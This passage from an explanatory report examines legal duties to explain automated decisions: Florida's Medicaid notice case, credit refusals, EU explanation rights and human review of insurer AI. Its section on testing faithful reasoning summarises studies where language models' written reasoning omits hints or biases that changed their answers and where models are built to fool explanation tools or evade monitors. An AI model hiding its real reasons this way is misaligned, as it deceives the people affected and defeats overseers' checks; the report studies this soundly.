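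Callers who reached an agent often still did not get an answer. About 313 agents statewide were trained to explain why someone had lost Medicaid, and not all of them were on duty at once. They could not see the deleted calculation either, so they had to reconstruct the limit from the same confusing table, in calls that were supposed to average six or seven minutes. In one recorded call, Lily Mezquita cited the state's policy on continuous cover for pregnant women, and the agent wrongly told her it was out of date. Callers who used the automated menu instead could hear the same phrase that was in their letter.

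Florida had recently created 200 more jobs for call-centre agents, but the centre's director agreed that these would not solve the problem. Florida also compared its arrangements with those in *Goldberg*, but Howard rejected the comparison because New York's caseworkers had to raise any doubts with the recipient before recommending an end to the payments, whereas Florida left people to find someone who could explain a decision it had already made.

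Florida also played down the risk of mistakes by describing the wrongful terminations discussed at trial as four cases out of four million, but nobody had checked the rest. The four came to light because the people affected had managed to find lawyers and fight the decision. Howard objected that the state could not withhold the information people need to detect errors and then argue that few people had detected any. At least some of the mistakes came from recurring software faults, which must have affected other people too.

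This reply is convincing, but the ruling gives no estimate of how many of the nearly 500,000 people should have kept their cover. If only 1% should have, that would be about 5,000 people.

### What the court ordered

The cost of improving the letters depended on which data the system had kept. Florida told the court that adding the income limit would be an "extra-large" project, because the system deleted that figure. The state was already replacing the whole system at an estimated cost of $183 million over six years, but it had scheduled the eligibility notices for the sixth year. It was starting the third year when the trial took place in the summer of 2024. Florida did not address the cost of printing the income, household size and category, which it still had on file.

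Howard built the order around that difference. Before Florida ends anyone's Medicaid over income, it must send a letter that clearly identifies who is losing cover and gives enough detail for that person to check the decision and decide whether to appeal. The letter must include at least:

- the household size and countable income that the state used
- the category in which the person had been receiving Medicaid
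- the reason for any change of category.

The letter must also let the reader find out which categories the state tested and what limits applied. Because the computer had not saved these, Howard allowed the letter to link to a table instead of listing them. The table has to show each limit as a single number, with all the standard allowances already added, so that readers do not have to do several rounds of subtraction. A state witness could think of no reason why this could not be done. In the terms of the *Mathews* balance, the judge had found a useful safeguard that would put fairly little burden on the state.

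Florida could not end anyone else's coverage because of income until its letters complied. It had sixty days to send corrected notices to people who had lost coverage and not regained it, and it would have to reinstate anyone it missed. The families had asked the court to restore everyone's coverage until proper notices went out, which the state estimated would cost $155 million a month. Howard refused because many of the 500,000 were ineligible and did not claim otherwise. People who received the corrected notice and requested a hearing in time would have their coverage restored while they waited.

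### The appeal and the rewrite

In March 2026, the State of Florida asked the appeals court to suspend the order. In its *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026), it pointed out that it had used these notices for 35 years and objected to having to recite individual data such as a recipient's income. The Eleventh Circuit refused the request in its *Order of the Court* (2026) of 1 April, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026). Florida therefore had to keep terminations paused until it corrected the letters, and had until 1 May to send new notices to people without cover or reinstate them.

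The two sides then argued about what a notice is for. The State of Florida's *Initial Brief* (2026) maintained that the letters were reasonably calculated to communicate the action the state intended to take. It also argued that the judge had never certified the complaint about the letters' structure as one the whole class could bring. The state's *Reply Brief* (2026) added that due process does not require case-specific findings or calculations. In the Florida Health Justice Project's *Answer Brief* (2026), the families defended an "accuracy" standard, which they traced to *Goldberg* and to *Mullane*, a 1950 Supreme Court case on notice. Under that standard, people must be able to judge whether the decision is correct. A letter that tells them only that they can object would meet Florida's standard, even if they cannot tell whether they should.

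The appeal judges were unsympathetic to the state at a hearing in August. "This is pretty bad," Judge Adalberto Jordan said, according to Sexton (2026), in *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters*. On 4 November 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld Howard's ruling and injunction. The letters were so confusing that even state employees sometimes could not tell whose cover was ending or why, according to Venkatasubban (2026), in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*. The injunction remains in place, according to *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, a page by the National Health Law Program, which also represents the families.

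By then Florida had already rewritten the letters, which it had said it couldn't fix. *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reported in July that the state did so within months under the court order. The work therefore took about six months at most from the January ruling, though the state had put it off until the last year of a six-year project. The comparison is slightly unfair to Florida, because Howard had excused it from the most difficult part, recovering data that the computer deleted. Still, the state had grouped the easy improvements with the difficult ones. It had also shown that it could make smaller changes quickly. Three weeks after the trial ended, it changed the software to keep code 241 so that caseworkers would no longer have to retype it.

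The case is good evidence that an agency can put individual facts in letters at very high volume. But Florida's computer applied written rules to data it already stored, so people who are given their income, household size and category can look up the limit and repeat the decision themselves. A letter about a predictive model's decision could list the data just as easily, but readers would have no simple table to look up, since the result depends on how the model combines many factors. So the case does not show that an agency using such a model could comply.

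### Credit refusals

American lenders have had to explain decisions based on scores since the 1970s. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to give people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must either state the principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough.

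In a traditional scoring system, the lender adds up the points an applicant earns for each factor. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the biggest shortfalls become the stated reasons. These invented scores show how the methods can differ.

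| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 10 | 30 | 26 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Income | 40 | 45 | 44 |

The applicant's largest shortfall was 20 points on existing debts when compared with people who barely passed, and 20 points on length of employment when compared with all applicants. Both comparisons are accurate, but they would lead to different advice about what to improve first.

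The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, which Florida's codes often failed to do. But the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a letter can contain little more than the words "length of employment". It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

Machine-learning models make it harder to choose the reasons, because their factors interact and may not have separate points to compare. Lenders can use attribution methods, which estimate how much each factor contributed to a result. Regulation B has no exception for complex models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for it, told lenders in 2022 that they could not use a model if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest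 phrase on the government's sample form. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending would generally need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

Unlike the families in Florida, applicants can get a free copy of a credit report the lender relied on and dispute any errors in it. Someone given a vague reason such as "delinquent past obligations" may therefore be able to find the record of a particular missed payment and check it. It is unclear how many people do this. Most mortgage lenders have to report their reasons for refusals to the government, but those reports do not cover what applicants did with the reasons. Lenders do not have to offer an appeal, so there are no reversal rates.

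### Reasons for removing online content

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies a similar duty to online platforms, which make far more decisions. When a platform removes or restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, Article 17 generally requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the type of restriction, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. It must also identify the law or term involved and explain why the content breaks it. Platforms do not have to send statements about deceptive commercial content posted in high volume.

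Article 17 requires the reasons to be as precise as reasonably possible and to allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. This is close to the standard Howard applied in Florida. Platforms other than small businesses must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined the 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They found large differences between the platforms and many inconsistencies in the data, with the most in X's records. Some records did not match the platforms' own transparency reports. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database had brought some gains,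 but that its structure gave platforms wide discretion over what to disclose.

The standard fields let people count decisions and compare platforms, which helps hold whole systems to account. They are less useful for judging whether any one decision was right, partly because the database does not contain the removed content. Platforms can also fill in the fields without explaining much, as Brandes found in a small sample. Users may have received more detail than the database contains, so these studies cannot show how useful the statements are to them.

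### When a standard notice allows a challenge

The important change in Florida's letters is that each one now has to include facts about the household that the reader can recognise as right or wrong. The state can still generate the letters from templates, without anyone composing an explanation for each family, because standard wording was not what made the old letters inadequate.

One way to test a notice is to imagine two people, one refused correctly and the other refused because of a typing error. If both would get the same letter, the letter gives the second person no way to find the mistake. Code 241 fails this test even when a caseworker uses it correctly, because "income too high" describes both cases. Adding the income figure would separate them, provided the letter also makes clear whose cover is ending and what limit the state applied. A credit notice that cites "length of employment"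 fails on its own, though the applicant might be able to get the underlying information from the lender or a credit report. A content notice that cites "hate speech" fails too, unless it identifies the words the platform objected to.

The test is harder to apply when a decision depends on judgement. A disability examiner who finds the medical evidence insufficient has no single figure to cite. The letter could still list the records the examiner had and the limitation those records failed to establish, so the claimant could see if a hospital's report never arrived. This takes more work than stating an income figure, because someone has to record those details while deciding the case.

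## Can an AI system explain its own decisions well enough for the law?

Unlike Florida's income rules, a predictive model has no published table where people can check their result. European courts have done more than most to work out what people should get instead.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has special rules for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this meant an explanation of the person's own result or only a general description of the system. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), answered the question in a dispute over a phone contract.

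### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reports that when she asked why, the company behind the assessment told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, even though the company had told her nothing more. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after that ruling.

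The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't do this by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of the system does not excuse it from explaining. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the score sent to CK was not the one behind the refusal, the company also had to explain the difference.

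An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to receive much more, so that she could check what the company told her. The expert's list included the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the scores the same rule had produced over the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not require all this. It pointed out that people can already check their own data through the general right to obtain a copy. But correct data does not prove that the explanation is true. CK had reason to doubt hers only because a very good score was inconsistent with a refusal.

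The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR.

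This is a sensible compromise for one determined complainant, because someone independent can compare the explanation with the model. It would be much harder for every refused customer, since each dispute needs an official or judge who can understand the model and weigh the interests in that case. The right also applies only to "solely automated" decisions, although the CJEU's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling extended that category to credit scores that a lender relies on heavily.

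### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person helps to make, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

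An office could probably meet much of that duty without examining the model. It might explain that software flagged the claim as doubtful and that an examiner reviewed it and found too little evidence of job-seeking. This would help the claimant, but it would not explain why the software flagged the claim.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a simplification package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, citing the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has no new start date. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the general date stands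 and that the dates have changed only for individual obligations and certain categories of system. On that reading, people have had the right since August 2026.

However, a company could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system, legally speaking, until December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* lists the duties that kept their original dates and does not mention Article 86. A court may have to settle the question.

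The European Union exempted high-risk systems already in use before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office with an unchanged older system might therefore not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until then.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that credit refusals therefore fall under the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Consumers can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the credit assessment, including its logic and risks. This right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender can't avoid explaining the assessment by having an employee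 approve the result.

### Britain, Colorado and California

Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has loosened the UK's version of the GDPR by giving organisations more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must give people information about such decisions, and let them respond, contest the outcome and have a person intervene. The Act does not specify how detailed the information must be. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data, which would include decisions on most disability claims. British courts may consider the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, but need not follow it because it came after Brexit.

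Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have made companies give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and to what degree AI contributed. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law still requires companies to tell people what part the software played in an adverse outcome, and to let them correct wrong data and ask for human review.

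In California, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until the same date to comply with new privacy regulations, so as of the end of 2026 neither state's new duties bind companies yet. Consumers will be able to ask about the logic of the system and how the business used its output in their case, though businesses may leave trade secrets out of their answers. The regulations cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only where the technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not bind government agencies.

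None of these laws prescribes a technical method for explaining decisions. Engineers mostly offer two methods, feature attribution and counterfactual explanation. A made-up credit score shows how they work.

### Two methods and one credit score

Suppose a lender calculates a score as follows and lends to anyone who gets at least 30:

score = 2 × years at address + income in $1,000s − 15 × missed payments

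An applicant has lived at the same address for 1 year, earns $30,000 and has missed 2 payments. The score is 2 + 30 − 30 = 2, so the lender refuses.

Feature attribution divides the result among the inputs, and it needs a baseline, which is another person or group to compare the applicant with. The average applicant in this example has lived at the same address for 5 years, earns $50,000 and has missed 1 payment. An applicant who only just passes has lived at the same address for 4 years, earns $37,000 and has also missed 1 payment.

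| Factor | Applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Gap | Points of someone who just passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 2 | 10 | −8 | 8 | −6 |
| Income | 30 | 50 | −20 | 37 | −7 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Total | 2 | 45 | −43 | 30 | −28 |

The main reason for the applicant's low score is income if the lender compares them with the average applicant, but missed payments if it compares them with someone who just passes. Both answers are correct, but the lender will normally give only one. As with American reason codes, the applicant has no way of knowing that another baseline would have given a different answer.

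The arithmetic is harder when factors interact, as they usually do in machine-learning models. Suppose the lender also deducts 10 points from anyone who earns less than $40,000 and has missed at least 2 payments. The applicant's score falls to −8, and it is no longer obvious how much of the shortfall is due to income.

One solution is to start with the average applicant and change one input at a time. If income changes first, it lowers the score by 20 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 25 because it also triggers the extra deduction. If the missed payment changes first, it lowers the score by 15 and income then lowers it by 30. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is an input's average effect over every possible order. It assigns 25 points to income and 20 to missed payments, while years at address still accounts for 8.

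With 20 factors there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so a popular program called SHAP usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. Another program, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. So an explanation from either program can be an approximation, and it also depends on the choice of comparison.

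A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Under the original formula, the applicant needed 28 more points. Any of these changes would have been enough:

- an income of $58,000
- 15 years at the same address
- no missed payments
- one missed payment and an income of $43,000.

The software has to choose which change to report. It often chooses the smallest, which depends on how the designer compares a year at an address with $1,000 of income. Some changes are impossible, such as going back and making a missed payment on time, although the missed payment may eventually drop off the credit record. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* therefore distinguishes explanations that only identify a change that would produce a different outcome from those that suggest something a person could do. For example, applicants might be able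 to cancel some credit cards, but they can't become younger.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed data and running the model again. This may make the approach the CJEU suggested for CK's case easier to enforce than a list of percentages. But a counterfactual doesn't guarantee the applicant a loan next year, because the lender may have changed the model by then.

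### Can these methods reveal a wrong decision?

Suppose the credit agency has confused the applicant with someone of the same name, and both missed payments belong to that other person. The correct score is 32, so the lender should have approved the loan. The applicant would probably spot the mistake if the lender's explanation mentioned two missed payments. An explanation based on low income would accurately describe how the formula treated the data, but it would not expose the mistake, because the applicant's income really is $30,000 and there would seem to be nothing to dispute.

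The lender's rule might also be wrong. Years at an address may be a poor sign of whether people repay, and the rule counts against anyone who has recently fled a violent home. Attribution can show that this factor lowered the applicant's score by 8 points, which helps in starting a complaint, but it can't show whether the factor should count. Even if the data and the rule are both sound, the applicant might still have repaid, and no description of the model's workings can establish whether they would have.

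Attribution is not always a reliable guide to the model either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for moderately complex models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments with models built to discriminate by race on real people's data but use harmless factors on the artificial data that the explanation programs generate. The programs often failed to identify race as the main factor. A lender would have to build such a model deliberately, but this is a good reason not to let the organisation under suspicion choose and run the test alone.

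Some European courts have accepted even less specific explanations. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both thought it was enough to disclose how much weight each factor carries across all cases. But income might carry half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case. The courts' approach is hard to defend now that the CJEU has recognised a right to an explanation of the individual result.

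The same paper argues that the law should require a justification instead of a technical account, just as judges are expected to justify their rulings but not to describe what happened in their brains. The paper compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in a Polish court. The judge usually follows the expert but isn't bound to, and can't justify the ruling merely by noting that an expert reached that conclusion. A bank that buys a score from an outside agency should likewise have to explain why the facts and the applicable rules support a refusal.

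European guidelines on automated decisions already recommend some of this. Organisations should explain which categories of data they use, why those data are relevant, how they build a profile and how they use it in the decision. An applicant can challenge this kind of explanation without any mathematics. For example, if a lender can't explain why years at an address should matter, the applicant has a real objection.

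The proposal's weakness is that a good justification might have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the model refused the applicant largely because of their postcode, and the bank wrote a careful letter about missed payments. The letter could satisfy a demand for facts, rules and argument, but it would fail to meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied". The applicant might spend months disputing the missed payments and get the same refusal. So a justification does not replace a faithful explanation, and language models have made the need for one more pressing.

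### Reasons for pennies

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Its training material contains many letters, judgments and official decisions, so it can reproduce their usual pattern of facts, rule and conclusion. Given a claimant's file and the word "refused", it will generally produce plausible reasons for refusing. If someone changes the word to "granted", it can often produce plausible reasons for granting the same claim, and neither set of reasons shows how anyone reached the outcome.

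Suppose a supplier charges $3 for every million tokens the model reads and $15 for every million it writes. A 600-word letter, about 800 tokens, would cost just over one cent to write, and a 300-page medical file, roughly 150,000 tokens, would cost 45 cents to read. At those prices, giving individual reasons for all 2.3 million disability claims that Social Security processed in fiscal 2025 would cost about $1.1 million.

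Someone still has to check the letters. If an official spent 10 minutes on each one, the agency would need about 190 people working full-time for a year. But 10 minutes is hardly enough to read 300 pages. At an hour for each claim, checking would take about 1,150 people, as many as writing the letters by hand. At these prices, writing reasons costs almost nothing, and the agency is limited by how much checking it can afford.

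Software can easily confirm that a medical report cited in a decision letter exists and contains the quoted sentence. It is harder to notice that the letter omits a later report contradicting the first, because that means searching the whole file for evidence that should have changed the argument. Neither check shows whether the stated reasons influenced the outcome.

### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

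Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks more trustworthy than a letter written afterwards, since the written steps can affect the answer. Researchers test whether the reasoning is reliable by changing something in the question and, if the answer changes, checking whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation can still leave out what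 changed the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) avoided planted hints, which are rather artificial. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This is much more encouraging than the 25% figure for the same model, but the test detects only inconsistency, so a model that consistently favoured one kind of claimant for an unstated reason would pass.

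In the experiment closest to mass decision-making, Karvonen and Marks (2025, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*) had models decide which job candidates to interview, and varied names and other details that signalled race and gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, with the models favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. A rejected candidate who read the models' written reasoning would have found no sign of this, only ordinary comments about skills and experience.

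There is also evidence that written reasoning is more informative when a task is difficult. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had trouble concealing their reasoning when they needed written steps to solve the problem. A complicated calculation of benefit entitlement might require such steps, but a judgement that someone's account "lacks credibility" might not, since a model can produce that phrase without working through anything.

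Developers have since replaced most of these models, and none of the experiments used real benefit claims, so an agency can't use the percentages to estimate how many of its own letters would be unfaithful. It would have to test its own system. If a letter gives a missing hospital report as the reason for refusal, staff could add a suitable report to the file and run the claim again several times, because a model's answers can vary. If the outcome stays the same, the stated reason may not have mattered, though this isn't proof, because the claimant might also have failed on another ground. The test costs a few dollars at most, provided the agency has kept the version of the model it used.

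### People rationalise as well

Officials' written reasons may be no more faithful than an AI system's explanations. Psychologists have good evidence that people often misreport why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers preferred the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked.

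In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained why they had preferred the face they had actually rejected.

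Choosing stockings or faces is very different from deciding a legal claim, and few people have any reason to think hard about such choices. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 32 US federal judges had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. Between judges, the researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, while the irrelevant facts had a large one. The judges' written reasons discussed law and policy and did not mention those facts. The study is small and uses one unusual case, but it is hard to dismiss because the participants were experienced judges doing something close to their normal work.

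This evidence makes it unreasonable to demand a perfect causal history from software while accepting a short paragraph from an examiner. It also supports Strandburg's view that the law requires reasons others can test, rather than a transcript of someone's thoughts. An examiner's reasons can be tested even when they are partly a rationalisation, because a supervisor can compare them with the evidence and the examiner's other decisions.

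A model's reasons are not necessarily as good as an examiner's. A hundred examiners have different prejudices, which may partly cancel out across a caseload, while an agency that uses one model applies the same hidden preference to every claim. A supervisor can also ask an examiner about evidence that the letter omitted. People can ask a language model the same question, but the answer will be more generated text, with the same doubt about whether it reflects how the model reached its decision.

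However, software is easier to test than a human examiner. An agency can run the same claim through a saved model a thousand times, changing only the claimant's sex or postcode. It can't do this with an examiner, who would remember the claim. Spamann and Klöhn needed a different group of judges for each version of their case, and they could see the effect of the defendant's character only by comparing the groups. The preference in the hiring experiment likewise emerged only from comparing interview rates, which no single applicant could have done.

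## Does a human reviewer make an automated decision accountable?

Organisations often respond to doubts about software by having a person approve its decisions. The law encourages this, because some of its strongest safeguards apply only when no human is involved in the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

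The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* ruling, made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". A lender refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ roughly how it calculated scores but would not disclose the factors or their weights, and said that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA worked out the score.

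The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that without this finding, it was less clear that a score counts as a decision. A lender whose staff often approve people with low scores might therefore get a different ruling. The legal test depends largely on how often people override the software, though the court did not set a figure.

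European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

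### Two insurers in court

The American health insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx to check whether a test or treatment is on its list of accepted procedures for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, a company doctor can sign the refusal along with many others. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) of the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company records, that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program uses simple matching, speeds up payment and runs only after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care.

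Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and a judge let part of the case proceed in 2025. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reported in September that Cigna was still fighting the case. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

If Cigna's list is medically sound, a doctor who reads every file may add little. In that case the list is a general rule, and Cigna could publish it and let patients show why it doesn't fit their case, as the US disability agency did with its grid. But the patients say their insurance plans promised them a medical director's judgement.

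The case against UnitedHealth concerns its nH Predict model, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Lokken's estate sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the model in place of doctors' judgement.

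The lawsuit is the source of the widely repeated claim that the model has a "90% error rate". The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals against these refusals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are right, almost nothing can be inferred from them about the 99.8% who didn't appeal. Potter also describes internal documents in which the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the model set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the model's prediction, with discipline for staff who missed it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, the margin is less than five hours. UnitedHealth says that the model is only a guide and that its medical directors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria.

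No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but allowed those for breach of contract, because the company had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) still described the case as a "putative" class action, meaning the judge had not yet allowed the estate to represent other patients. The latest entry in Georgetown Law's list of major filings is a scheduling order from 18 September 2026.

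### Medicare's trial of AI review

Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally paid for most treatment without approving it first. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a trial called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must either get approval before providing any of 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

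Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also scores the speed and accuracy of their decisions, but the digital-rights group EFF, which sued for the trial's records, found that a low score cuts payments by only 5–10%.

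Suppose a company gets 10% of the savings and a doctor asks to perform a $5,000 procedure. The company earns nothing if it approves the request and $500 if it refuses, or $450 after the largest cut for poor quality. A reviewer who overrules the software's recommendation to refuse therefore costs their employer at least $450. The prospect of an appeal changes this only if patients or their doctors are likely to appeal.

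CMS says that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), EFF questions whether those clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software.

The records EFF published in October 2026 include letters of complaint from CMS to four of the six companies, sent during the first three months. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the limit was three. It had learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. It asked Virtix, in Washington state, about blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusals. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems, which it said had not affected clinical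 review.

As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. They are mostly about delays and paperwork, and contain little about how clinicians treat the software's recommendations. Records that EFF released in September show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in those three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. Reviewers may have been careless, or many of the requests may have been unjustified. The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told Think Global Health that CMS tracks refusal rates across the programme, so the agency could at least publish those rates.

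The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. The Senate voted 50–46 in July against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial, but that bill stalled, and the trial was still running in November.

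### Software drafts, an official signs

Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, AI drafts a ruling for a human referee to sign. A referee who spends three hours on each ruling completes fewer than three in an eight-hour day, but could sign 96 at the five minutes each that the employment department hoped for. The department investigates the discrepancy whenever a referee revises a draft. This is a good way to find faults in the software, but it also makes agreeing with a draft much less trouble than disagreeing.

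Pasquale also relays the concern that a Nevada court can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. Courts defer because the referee is supposed to have weighed the evidence. If the referee only signed the software's draft, the court would be deferring to the software.

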